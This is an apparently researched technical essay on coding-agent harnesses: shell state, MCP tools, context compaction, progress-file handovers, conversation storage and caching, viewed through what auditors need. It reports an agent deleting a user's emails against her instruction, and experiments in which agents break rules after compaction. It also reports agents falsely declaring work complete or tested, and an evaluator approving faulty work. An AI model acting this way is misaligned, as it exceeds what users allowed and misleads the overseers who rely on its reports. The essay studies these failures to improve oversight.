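The record of a shell command also depends on the shell it ran in. Codex starts a new process for each command and lets the model specify the working folder as an argument. Anthropic's guide to giving Claude a shell, *Bash tool*, instead has the developer's application keep one shell open, so the folder and any settings carry over from one command to the next.

Suppose the agent sets the time zone to UTC in a persistent shell at step 6 of the date-parsing task. At step 20 it runs the test, which passes only because of that setting. The record of step 20 contains the test command and the passing result. A reader who runs the same command in a new shell will see it fail, and will have to search back through 14 steps for the reason. If every command ran in a fresh shell, the agent would have to set the time zone in the test command itself, where the reader would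 see it.

An earlier call can even change the language in which a later call's input is written. OpenHands' *Agent interactive terminal* describes an agent that starts the Python interpreter in one call and types Python code into it in the next. A checker that looked at the second call alone would misread the code as a shell command.

A persistent shell also makes it harder to tell where one result ends. Anthropic's sample code follows each command with an instruction to print a unique marker, then collects output until the marker appears. It merges error messages with ordinary output and returns only the text, without an exit code, so a command that fails silently leaves the same result as one that succeeds silently. If the output doesn't end with a line break, its last line runs into the marker and the sample discards that line. A developer can fix both problems in a few lines of code,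 but they can affect logs from any unmodified copy of the sample.

A command run in a fresh shell can also depend on things its record omits. Each new process inherits settings from the harness that the log may not list. Installed packages persist between commands, and background programs may too. If the agent starts a server at step 8, a test at step 15 can depend on it even though the test's record doesn't mention it.

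A terminal's history is a poor substitute for a log. Cloudflare's sandbox service offers single commands and a persistent terminal, but the terminal keeps output in a fixed-size buffer, so old output can disappear. A Microsoft protocol also lets both ends of the connection trim a terminal's contents, but it lets the host record which session, turn and tool call are using the terminal, which helps a reader match output to the call that produced it. The harness should copy each result into the session log when it arrives.

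### Tools from outside the harness

Tools that arrive over MCP, the standard interface to outside programs, come with their own schemas. OpenHands converts each schema into an Action and each result into an Observation, so the harness validates MCP calls the same way it validates calls to built-in tools. However, the executor only passes the call to the outside program. The log contains what the harness sent and what came back. Anything the program does in between happens in someone else's system and is recorded only if that system's owner records it.

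A valid schema doesn't guarantee an accurate description. For example, the Codex tool definitions that Bolin prints include a weather tool supplied over MCP. Its name refers to a forecast and its arguments are a latitude and a longitude, but its description refers to weather alerts for a US state. A validator would accept this definition because validators don't compare names with descriptions. The mismatch is harmless here, but a tool with "read" in its name could also write to a database, and a rule based on the name would allow the call.

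The list of tools can also change during a session, because an MCP server can notify the harness that it has added, removed or altered a tool. If Codex acts on the notice partway through a long conversation, it loses the saved computation for the prompt, since tool definitions come near the beginning. An early version of Codex had the same problem because it didn't list MCP tools in a consistent order. A harness that ignores the notice keeps the saved computation but may go on offering a tool that no longer exists.

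An auditor needs to know which tool definitions the model had at a given step. OpenHands logs the tool schemas with the system prompt, which is enough if they stay the same. If a server changes a tool's description at step 25, a log with only the original list will mislead anyone reviewing a call at step 30. The harness needs to log each new version, or at least log its fingerprint and store a copy.

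### The case for code as the main action format

Many builders prefer shell commands despite what they leave out of the record. Fu and colleagues argue more generally for code as the medium between a model and its surroundings. Code is executable, so the harness can test what the model proposes. People and programs can inspect it. It also keeps state, since a script or test that the agent writes at one step is available at the next.

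There are also practical reasons to give an agent a shell. It can use every program on the machine without a separate definition for each, which saves space in the prompt. One command can search, filter and edit, where typed tools might need a dozen calls. Capable models use a shell well. The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested solved more tasks at lower cost with only a shell, although the smallest did much worse.

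The argument from inspection is the weakest of these for auditing. A script records exactly what the agent asked the computer to do, often more precisely than a series of separate edits does, but its effects depend on the files and settings present when it runs, as with the command that might rewrite a migration. An auditor therefore needs a record of both the script and its effects.

A tool can also combine features of typed calls and free-form code. OpenAI lets developers define tools that accept plain text and restrict that text with a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. For example, a tool could accept only the test command followed by the name of a file in the tests folder. The model would write a shell command, and constrained decoding would prevent it from writing any other command. OpenAI advises keeping such grammars simple, because a model held to a complicated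 one may produce text that is valid but wrong.

Few coding agents can do without a general shell, because projects build and test their code in too many ways to anticipate. For the date-parsing task, a sensible setup would send edits through the typed tool, keep the shell for tests and searches, and compare the project's files before and after every shell command. Both the sandbox and the editing tool should enforce the ban on migration edits, because the agent can still edit files from the shell with sed.

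## Keeping long tasks within the context window

Diffs, test logs and file comparisons make each step easier to audit, but they also make the history longer. The basic loop never removes anything from the list it sends to the model, and Bolin points out that each new turn starts with everything from the previous turns.

If the harness can fill 100,000 tokens, the opening instructions take 4,000 and an average step adds 1,600, the window is full after 60 steps, or sooner if some results are large. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a bug-fixing run in which one tool result had 26,684 characters, which is very roughly 6,700 tokens, or about four average steps. Long tasks need far more than 100,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) uses one benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from scratch and another in which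 they train small language models. An average run on either produces several hundred thousand tokens.

If the harness doesn't manage the context, the run ends when the window is full. Fan and colleagues turned off all context management and tested an agent on a set of real bug reports. With a 32,000-token window, 79% of runs overflowed, mostly while the agent was still looking for the code it had to change. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens reduced the share to 9%.

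### Problems before the window is full

A long history can also hurt a model's performance before the context window is full. Salle and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that models make less use of information in the middle of a long input, and a 2025 finding by Hong and colleagues that performance falls as the input grows, even when the relevant information is there. Anthropic saw its models lose coherence on long coding tasks as the window filled. Some also began wrapping up their work too early as they neared the limit, which the company calls "context anxiety".

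Old material in a coding agent's prompt is often wrong as well as distracting. If the agent reads the date parser at step 3 and edits it at step 20, the prompt contains the old text of the file and, much later, a diff that changes it. An error message from step 10 stays in the prompt after the agent has fixed its cause. Neither the old text nor the error message is marked as out of date, so the model has to work out what is still current.

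It isn't clear how much this matters for recent models. Salle and colleagues set the harness to compact the history at different lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The choice of length had no measurable effect on task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. Either long histories do little harm in this range, or they do about as much harm as compacting more often.

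### Stubs first, summaries later

The harness that Fan and colleagues built shrinks the history in two stages, starting with the cheaper one. It divides the history into three parts. The opening part, which contains the system prompt and the task description, always stays word for word. So do the most recent steps, up to 30% of the usable window and never fewer than two steps. Only the middle part can shrink. After each step, the harness does the following:

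1. It adds the model's reasoning, the tool call and the result to the history.
2. If the history has reached the soft threshold, 60% of the usable window, it saves every bulky tool result in the middle part to outside storage and leaves a short stub in its place.
3. If the history is still at or above the hard threshold, 85% of the usable window, it has the model summarise the oldest events in the middle part, and the summary replaces them.

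Elision replaces old results with stubs, following a fixed rule that needs no model call. Compaction summarises the oldest events using a separate call to the same model, with no tools available.

With a usable window of 100,000 tokens, the soft threshold is 60,000 tokens, the hard threshold is 85,000, and the recent steps can take up to 30,000. The figures below are invented but follow the rule. "Other old material" means the model's own messages, the arguments of its tool calls, and results too small to be worth replacing.

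| Tokens in the prompt | Soft threshold first crossed | After elision | Much later, after more elision | After a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instructions | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Running summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Old bulky results, or their stubs | 24,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Other old material | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 12,000 |
| Recent steps | 28,000 | 28,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
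| Total | 61,000 | 37,500 | 86,000 | 48,000 |

The first elision frees 23,500 tokens because tool results make up most of the old material. Later elisions free less because the model's own messages and the text of its edits accumulate, and the rule doesn't remove them. Eventually the history passes 85,000 tokens even with every bulky old result reduced to a stub. The harness waits until this point to generate a summary. Fan and colleagues found that eliding first and summarizing later was cheaper overall than using either method alone, with similar success rates.

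Each stub gives the number of lines and characters removed and an identifier, which the model can pass to a tool called recall_event to get the original back. Models hardly ever did so. No model used the tool in 36 of the 64 experimental settings that offered it, and the largest models almost never used it in any setting. Salle and colleagues similarly saved the whole history to a file before each summary and gave the agent the file's location, but this didn't improve task scores either.

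The stored originals are more useful to an auditor than to the agent. A stub also prompts the model to read the file or run the command again, which is often better when the agent needs the current contents. But a file read again at step 50 may differ from the one the model read at step 3, and only the stored copy can show what the model had read when it chose its edit. That copy may still be incomplete, since Fan and colleagues' harness cuts tool results to 24,000 characters. A full record would have to save the output before the cut.

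### Shortening results by age

Lewis tested a gentler rule in a harness called Yuj. It has no effect until the estimated prompt reaches half the window. From then on, the newest four tool results stay complete, and each older result keeps only its beginning and end, with a marker where the middle was. The number of characters a result may keep depends on its age, meaning how many newer tool results have arrived since. Each time the age doubles, the limit halves:

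limit at age 2a = ½ × limit at age a

For example, a result limited to 4,096 characters at age 8 would be limited to 2,048 at age 16 and 512 at age 64. In the run with the 26,684-character result, shortening began at step 60 and eventually left 512 characters (about 2%) of that result in view. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the rule removed text in 83% of runs, typically starting at step 10.

Keeping the start and end suits test logs, which often begin with the command's settings and finish with a list of failures. It works less well for source files, where the relevant function could be anywhere. Fan and colleagues' stubs replace the whole result, so the model can detect that it is gone. A shortened file might look usable even when the important lines are missing, although the marker should help.

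Lewis's rule never shortens the task description or the model's own messages, so no instruction from the developer can disappear. It also has no second stage, so on a long enough run the messages alone would fill the window, a problem that summaries solve.

Both rules change earlier parts of the prompt, which invalidates the cached computation for everything after the change. Replacing a result with a stub does this once. Shortening a result in stages can do it several times, which a developer would have to weigh against the tokens saved.

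### Summaries written by a model

A summary can shorten anything, including the model's own reasoning, but a model has to choose what to keep. Fan and colleagues' prompt asks for the goal, the files touched, the work done, the work pending, errors and fixes, the current state and the next step. When a summary already exists, the model updates it and drops whatever it considers stale. No heading covers things the user has forbidden. A ban in the task description is safe because that part of the history is kept word for word, but one that the user adds at step 20 will end up in the middle part, where the model decides whether to keep it.

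Other harnesses replace more of the conversation with a summary. According to Salle and colleagues, most start summarising when the window is 90 to 95% full. In OpenCode, the harness they used, the model then continues from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to carry on, so it loses the developer's first message unless the summary repeats it.

Codex originally compacted the conversation history only when the user typed a command. The model wrote a summary in ordinary text, and Codex used it as the new input. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a set limit, by sending it to a special OpenAI endpoint. Bolin explains that the endpoint returns a shorter list of items to replace the old one, including a compaction item with encrypted content, which he describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

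The encrypted compaction item may well carry over more than a page of text could, but it is worse for an auditor because the client can store it without being able to read it. If the ban on migration edits isn't in the readable items, nobody looking at the developer's copy can tell whether the encrypted item preserved it. Encrypted reasoning poses the same problem, but a compaction item may replace hours of work, including the user's own words.

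### The working view and the record

The working view, which is the version of the history that the model receives at a given step, has to shrink on a long task, but the record doesn't. *Scaling Managed Agents* draws the same distinction between the session and Claude's context window. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can fetch any part of the session log, such as the events just before a particular action, and reshape it before sending it to the model. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can reliably predict which tokens a later step will need, so discarding any of them should be reversible. It also notes that compacted messages can be recovered only if they were stored.

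Lewis separates the two in the same way on a single machine. Yuj holds the full conversation in memory, builds a new view from it before each model call, and writes the complete run to separate files.

For auditing, storing the originals is only half of what the harness has to do. Suppose the log contains the developer's ban at step 1 and a migration edit at step 61, and nothing about compaction. An auditor would probably conclude that the model ignored an instruction. If a summary at step 60 had dropped the ban, the model never had the instruction when it made the edit, and the fault lies with the harness. A log with every message and no record of the view can therefore point to the wrong cause. The harness also has to record each change to the view, in an entry such as this:

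```
view_change   before_step   61
              trigger       history above 85% of window
              replaced      events 2 to 140
              originals     kept in session log
              summary       (full text)
              written_by    model name, version and prompt
```

What such an entry needs depends on the method.

| Method | What the log needs, besides the originals, to rebuild the view |
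|---|---|
| Stubs | Which results became stubs, and before which step |
| Shortening by age | The version and settings of the rule |
| Model-written summary | The full text of the summary and the events it replaced |
| Codex's compaction endpoint | The whole returned list, part of which stays unreadable |

Fixed rules make the model's view easier to reconstruct than summaries do. Given the complete record, the code and the settings, an auditor can run Lewis's rule again and reproduce exactly what the model had in view at step 61. Summarizing again may produce different text, so the log must contain the summary the model used. A simpler option is to save every request in full. This takes much more space, since most of each request repeats the last one, but it leaves nothing to reconstruct on the client's side.

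### Instructions lost in compaction

The best-known case involves an email assistant rather than a coding agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the assistant OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. OpenClaw deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue wrote that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

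This is Yue's own diagnosis, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents the loss of the instruction as something she reported. She had also removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one. The text of the summary would have shown whether the instruction was lost. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford responded to the case by calling for an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions. That audit would need the summary as well as the list of deletions.

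Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

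The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. By the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 that had kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason deletions continued is that a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional email and spam.

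These sessions don't show whether the missing instruction caused the deletions or tended to go missing in sessions that were already going badly. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* by editing the summaries. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in the full history, but it broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out. The rate returned to zero after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. How well an agent appears to follow rules can also depend on which model writes its summaries. When Chen had some models continue from other models' summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of trials with DeepSeek-V4's summaries, compared with 7% with its own.

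Across seven models and nine tasks, none of the agents in Chen's main experiment broke a rule before compaction, and 30% did afterwards. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. When Chen never gave the agents a rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so a model that loses a rule mostly goes back to what it would have done without it. Compaction had little effect on rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not revealing personal data, but a large effect on local rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. The ban on migration edits is a local rule, because developers often want a migration edited.

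Chen used short sessions and deliberately tight summaries, so his rates are probably higher than they would be for a coding agent with longer summaries. Salle and colleagues studied conditions closer to everyday use: 44 real coding sessions in which Claude Code had compacted the history at least once. They used a language model to list the constraints that users had given before compaction, and found that 81% of the 269 constraints were still in the next summary. Descriptions of what to build were lost 6.2% of the time, while instructions not to do or touch something were lost 36.8% of the time. The sample is small, and the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19% when a second model was used as a judge, but the gap between the two kinds of instruction is wide.

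Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, so it may drop restrictions, which it needs only to continue *correctly*. If the summary omits the product description, the agent can recover it from its half-finished files, but it can't recover the restrictions that way because the code doesn't record them.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In the benchmark on rebuilding programs, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of them were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and about 2.7 from the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule left out of one can't be recovered in later ones. Omissions varied widely by model, averaging 2.7 rules per summary for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. In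 these runs, however, any cheating started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it began.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much heavier losses with other models. The summarisers they tested kept an average of 17% of the constraints inserted into long conversations, and none kept more than 28.6% of those that occurred naturally in coding tasks. Most of the models tested were open, which may account for much of the difference from Claude Code. For one summariser, marking a constraint as important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%, so developers can't rely on writing "IMPORTANT" before a ban to preserve it.

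### How the migrations ban disappears, and how to keep it

In the date-parsing task, suppose the developer writes: fix the failing date test, and do not touch the migrations folder. The harness replaces the whole history when it compacts. After 60 steps the agent has changed the parser, found the old date format in several other files and run out of room. The model writes this summary:

```
Goal        Make the failing date test pass
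Done        Changed the format in src/dates.py; test still fails
Finding     The old format also appears in other files
Next step   Replace the old format wherever it appears
```

Every line is true, and an engineer could continue from it. At step 61 the agent runs a shell command that replaces the format throughout the project, including in an old migration. Its prompt contains no instruction to leave the folder alone. The test passes, and the agent reports success.

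The simplest remedy is to keep the opening message word for word, as Fan and colleagues' harness does. Chen compared four compaction methods and found that the one that kept the oldest messages had no violations, while the one that kept only the newest had the most. Keeping the opening message protects the ban if the developer included it there, but people often add restrictions later, after seeing the agent do something they don't like.

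Pinning also covers those restrictions. The harness copies each one into a protected list and reinserts the list unchanged into the prompt after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. It works only for restrictions that someone can state as a rule, and the harness has to find them first.

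Wang, Zhang and colleagues automated that search. A small model reads each user message, adds any restriction it finds to a registry, and never processes the tool results that make up most of the history. The harness then appends the registry to the summary:

new view = summary of the history + registry of restrictions

The registry contained over 90% of the restrictions in all three main test settings. In a multiple-choice test, models followed the restrictions 93 to 96% of the time. A working version also needs to handle cases where the developer changes their mind. If the developer later allows one migration edit, the prompt should include both the ban and the exception, and the log should record who made the exception.

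A pinned ban is only text in a prompt, and the inbox experiment shows that a model may disregard an instruction in its context. Checks in the editing tool and the sandbox are better for enforcing a ban on a folder because they work whatever the summary contains. Pinning is most useful for restrictions that software can't easily check, such as "ask me before you change how customers see dates".

### Handing over to a fresh context window

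Compaction lets the same agent continue with a shortened history. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which learns about the earlier work only from files, so anything not recorded there is lost. Anthropic used resets because compaction didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, a problem called context anxiety.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long task that spans several context windows to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A summary of the same title lists what went wrong without a proper handover. Some agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code with no notes. Some later agents found a partly finished project and declared it complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them end to end.

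Anthropic's first design deals with these problems through two roles. An initializer agent runs once, in the first context window, and prepares the project. Notes on a talk at AI Engineer's 2026 European conference list what it creates:

- a feature list, with a flag for each feature that records whether it passes its tests
- a progress file
- a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code
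- a script that sets up the project.

In each later context window, a new coding agent starts by checking which folder it is in and reading the progress file. It then does a limited piece of work and leaves an updated account for the next agent. Anthropic explains that the progress file and the Git history together let a new agent quickly understand the state of the work. The script has a similar purpose, and Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), credits it with ensuring that "every session starts with a working app".

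The feature list helps keep an agent from declaring the work finished too early, since an agent that finds 40 features still marked as failing has a clear reason to continue. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one, but the format doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a feature it can't build from the list.

In 2026 Anthropic described a second design with three roles. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the product one feature at a time, in work periods called sprints. An evaluator then uses the running application through a browser, as a user would, and grades it against set criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults. The agents communicate through files. Before each sprint, the generator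 proposes what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree on a "sprint contract". One contract had 27 criteria for a single part of a program.

The design includes a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Anthropic asked the full three-agent system and a single agent to build a tool for making simple video games. The single agent's product looked reasonable at first, but characters in the game didn't respond to the controls, and nothing on the screen explained why. The three-agent system's game was playable, though it had faults and cost over 20 times as much to make. This is one comparison, judged by the engineer who built the system, so it illustrates the problem but isn't a reliable measure of the improvement.

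Having a second agent judge the work made strict evaluation easier to achieve, but the evaluator still needed a lot of work. In early runs it found real faults, decided they didn't matter and approved the product anyway. The engineer repeatedly checked its logs for judgments he or she disagreed with and rewrote its instructions.

Parts of both designs have become unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 showed little context anxiety, so the three-agent version ran without resets and relied on automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the work once, at the end. Anthropic kept the planner and evaluator, although the evaluator was worth running only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

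### Progress files as claims

A false entry in an unchecked progress file can affect all the work after a reset, because the new agent has no memory to compare the file with. Suppose the first agent on the date-parsing task runs only one test but writes, "Date parser fixed. All tests pass. Migrations untouched." The next agent may then build on a parser that causes three other tests to fail.

Each of these sentences is a checkable claim. The session log should contain the test command and its result, and rerunning the full test suite shows whether the claim still holds. Comparing the project's files before and after the session shows whether the migrations folder changed. A harness can run both checks automatically before it starts the next agent and attach the results to the progress file, so that the new agent receives the evidence along with the previous agent's account.

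The same caution applies to the flags in the feature list. If the coding agent sets them, a flag marked "passes" is only the agent's claim that the feature works. A better design would have the harness run the test, set the flag itself, and reject any change to the list that removes a feature or weakens its description.

The handover must also include any restrictions on the work. A coding agent that starts with an empty context window and a progress file about date formats will not see the ban on migrations unless the initializer has written it down or the harness has pinned it. Compaction can lose a restriction in the same way, but handover files are easier to audit because they are ordinary text. If each agent commits them to Git, anyone can see what the next agent had available to read and when the ban disappeared.

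Git commits are stronger evidence than progress notes because they contain the files themselves, but the commit messages are still the agent's own account. An agent with a shell can also rewrite the project's history, so the harness should keep a copy of each commit somewhere the agent can't access. To check the migrations ban, an auditor should compare the folder across every commit. Comparing only the first and last commits would miss a migration that the agent changed and ran against a database in one session, then restored in the next.

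## Where the conversation is stored between model calls

Git preserves an agent's work between context windows, but it doesn't store the conversation. Either the client or the provider has to supply the conversation before every step. The client is the software that calls the model, which for a coding agent is usually the harness on the developer's machine.

OpenAI offers four arrangements for storing the conversation. In a full resend, the client sends the whole history with every call. With stored responses, OpenAI saves each response under an identifier, and the client sends that identifier in the `previous_response_id` field, along with any new input. Connection memory uses the same field, but OpenAI keeps the history only in a server's memory and only while the connection stays open. In a hosted session, OpenAI also runs the harness, and the client sends tasks and receives events.

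The table applies OpenAI's standard terms and assumes that the customer has turned off optional storage for the full resend and for connection memory.

| Arrangement | Who holds a copy | Who can read it | What survives a lost connection | What an auditor must request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resend | The client; OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, usually for up to 30 days | The client, except encrypted items; OpenAI, while its logs last | The whole history, because the client can send it again | The client's session log, with the settings of each request |
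| Stored responses | OpenAI, for 30 days by default; the client, if it keeps a log | The customer, through a dashboard or the API; OpenAI | Every stored response | The response identifiers, and the responses before they expire |
| Connection memory | One OpenAI server, for up to 60 minutes; the abuse-monitoring logs; the client, if it keeps a log | The same as for a full resend | Only what the client has kept | The client's session log, with the response identifiers in order |
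| Hosted session | OpenAI, until the customer deletes it | The customer, through a dashboard or the API; OpenAI | The whole session, including actions that await the client | Saved items, turns and traces, before anyone deletes the session |

According to its guide to conversation state, OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Even a client that resends the full conversation with each call leaves a copy with OpenAI unless it sets the "store" option to false. The 30-day limit does not apply to responses that belong to a conversation object, a longer-lived record that OpenAI also offers.

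A hosted session requires the least work from the client. OpenAI runs the Codex harness in its Agents API and handles compaction and recovery. If the connection drops, the client retrieves the session to see which actions are waiting for it. An auditor can use the saved items, the record of each turn and the exportable trace described in OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, and can match each command to the agent or subagent that ran it. But the API doesn't indicate whether it has truncated a command's output. If the saved output of a test run contains no failure, the auditor can't tell whether the test passed or the failure was in output that was cut.

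The conversation and the files may also have separate records. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* describes a session, which lasts up to 30 days, as a sandbox with its saved files. The conversation is a separate object, so an auditor who wants to compare what the agent reported with what it left on disk has to request both the conversation and the session's files.

### What resending costs

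Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens, each call adds 2,000 to the history, and the agent makes 100 calls without compaction. With S for the starting length, a for the tokens added per call and N for the number of calls, the totals are:

```
full resend   =  N × S  +  a × N(N − 1)/2
              =  100 × 10,000  +  2,000 × 4,950
              =  10,900,000 tokens

incremental   =  S  +  a × (N − 1)
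              =  10,000  +  2,000 × 99
              =  208,000 tokens
```

The full resend transmits about 52 times as many tokens. The gap widens on longer tasks because the full-resend total grows with the square of the number of calls. At 200 calls, it reaches 41.8 million tokens, compared with 408,000 for the incremental total. The incremental figure is slightly too high because part of each 2,000 tokens is the model's own reply, which the provider already has.

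At about four bytes per token, this traffic of 10.9 million tokens comes to roughly 44 megabytes over the whole task, which is manageable on an ordinary connection but a bigger problem on a poor one. InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* describes an attempt to use Claude Code on a plane, where requests were timing out by the third or fourth step.

When the client sends only an identifier and a new tool result, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. The 100 calls therefore come to 10.9 million input tokens under either arrangement. Prompt caching lowers the bill and works with both.

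### Prompt caching

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, called key-value states, which it uses again when processing later tokens. A token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 106,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same in both, so the provider can save them after the first call and load them for the second. The model then has to process only the new tokens.

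Changing early text alters the values for every token that follows, even where the later text is the same, so the values saved from that point on can't be reused.

OpenAI's guide to prompt caching gives the prices. For GPT-5.6 and later models, writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading one back costs 0.1 times that price on most models. If every call in the example finds the previous call's entry, the cost is:

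| | Tokens | Rate | Cost, in ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the cache | 208,000 | 1.25 | 260,000 |
| Read from the cache | 10,692,000 | 0.1 | 1,069,200 |
| Total | 10,900,000 | | 1,329,200 |

Caching cuts the input cost by about 88%. Bolin says that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. This fairly describes the new tokens the model processes, but the charge for cache reads still grows quadratically. Reads make up 80% of the total in the example, and their share rises as the task gets longer, so the price of a read matters a great deal for long tasks. Anthropic cut its price for cache reads by 75% in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

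These prices give builders a strong reason to append changes to the prompt. Suppose the developer tightens the agent's permissions just before call 50, when the prompt is 108,000 tokens long. If the harness adds a short message at the end, it reads 106,000 tokens from the cache and writes about 2,000, which costs as much as 13,100 ordinary tokens. If it rewrites the first lines instead, it has to write all 108,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs as much as 135,000 ordinary tokens.

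Providers let clients change a model's instructions or settings partway through a conversation. On GPT-6 models, a client can append an item that changes how much reasoning the model does from then on. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists system messages that a client can insert mid-conversation. Like Codex's appended permission messages, these changes leave a dated record for auditors.

Some changes don't appear in the list, though. OpenAI advises developers to keep tool definitions the same and restrict tools through a separate request setting. At call 50, the prompt could still contain the editing tool's definition even though the model could not call it. A log of only the conversation items would not show this restriction, so the harness should also save each request's settings.

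The cache is no use as a record because it contains numerical values instead of text, and OpenAI deletes them within 24 hours. The count of cached tokens returned with each response is more useful. A sudden drop in that count can mean that the harness rewrote the history, but the cache entry may also have expired, or the request may have gone to a machine that didn't hold it.

Cache expiry can also make approvals more expensive. By default, OpenAI guarantees the cached price for 30 minutes after an entry's last use. If the agent asks permission to edit a migration at call 50 and the developer answers two hours later, the next call may cost as much as 135,000 ordinary tokens instead of 13,100. That adds about 9% to the input cost of the whole task, a small expense for a review that might prevent damage to a live database. A developer who expects long waits can pay more to write cache entries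 that last at least 12 hours.

### How Codex changed its design in 2026

In January 2026, Codex resent the full history with every call. Bolin acknowledged that the total data sent grew quadratically over a conversation and that previous_response_id would reduce it. He said Codex didn't use it mainly because stateless requests are simpler for the API provider and because storing the data that the identifier refers to would conflict with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. He also noted that running the model generally cost far more than network traffic, so there was little to gain.

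Faster models made API overhead a larger share of the wait. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced roughly 65 tokens per second, while OpenAI wanted GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark to produce over 1,000. Suppose a reply has 650 tokens and the API adds half a second. At 65 tokens per second, generating the reply takes ten seconds and the overhead is about 5% of the wait. At 1,000 tokens per second, generating it takes 0.65 seconds and the overhead is about 43%.

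From about November 2025, OpenAI's engineers worked on speeding up individual requests. They reduced the time before the first token by close to 45%, but this wasn't enough for the new model. The API treated each request as independent, so it checked and prepared the full history every time, even though most of it hadn't changed.

OpenAI's first prototype treated an agent's whole run as a single long response. When the model requested a tool, the server paused, sent the request to the client, waited for the result and carried on. This removed nearly all the repeated work, but developers would have had to learn a new and more complicated interface. The released version keeps the familiar request format and `previous_response_id`, and runs over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can keep sending messages. While it is open, the server holds the previous response, the earlier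 items, the tool definitions and the tokens it has already prepared.

OpenAI introduced WebSocket mode in February 2026. By late April, most of Codex's API traffic used it, and early users had reported agent loops up to 40% faster. Accounts of Codex that rely on the January article are therefore out of date on this point.

The new design also works for customers with ZDR because, according to OpenAI's current guide to WebSocket mode, the server keeps the history only in memory and never writes it to disk. Bolin had objected to stored data, which the identifier does not require in this design.

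InfoQ's independent benchmark also showed a gain, though a smaller one. It used three small coding tasks with simulated tool results and ran each configuration three times. With GPT-5.4, connection memory cut the data sent per task by 82%, from 176 to 32 kilobytes, and the average time by 29%, from 40.8 to 28.9 seconds. With GPT-4o-mini, the time fell by 15%. The reduction in data sent follows directly from the design, but the time saving is less certain. The models chose their own steps, and the data received with GPT-5.4 also fell by 29%, so some runs may have been faster because the models did less work.

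xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes a very similar feature and reports up to about 20% lower latency. xAI was comparing it with ordinary requests that already used identifiers, so its figure leaves out whatever a client gains by switching from full resends.

### Recovering from a lost connection

An OpenAI connection lasts at most 60 minutes, and xAI's lasts 25. When the connection closes, the server's in-memory copy of the history disappears. If the client then sends an old identifier and OpenAI has no stored copy, the API returns an error, and the client has to start a new chain by sending the full history. This can also happen while the connection is open, because a failed call usually removes the response it referred to from the server's memory.

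A five-hour session must therefore reconnect at least four times, and a harness that uses connection memory still needs a complete copy of the current history. Reconnecting adds a modest amount of traffic. In the earlier example, reconnecting at call 50 means sending 108,000 tokens instead of 2,000, which brings the total for the task to 314,000.

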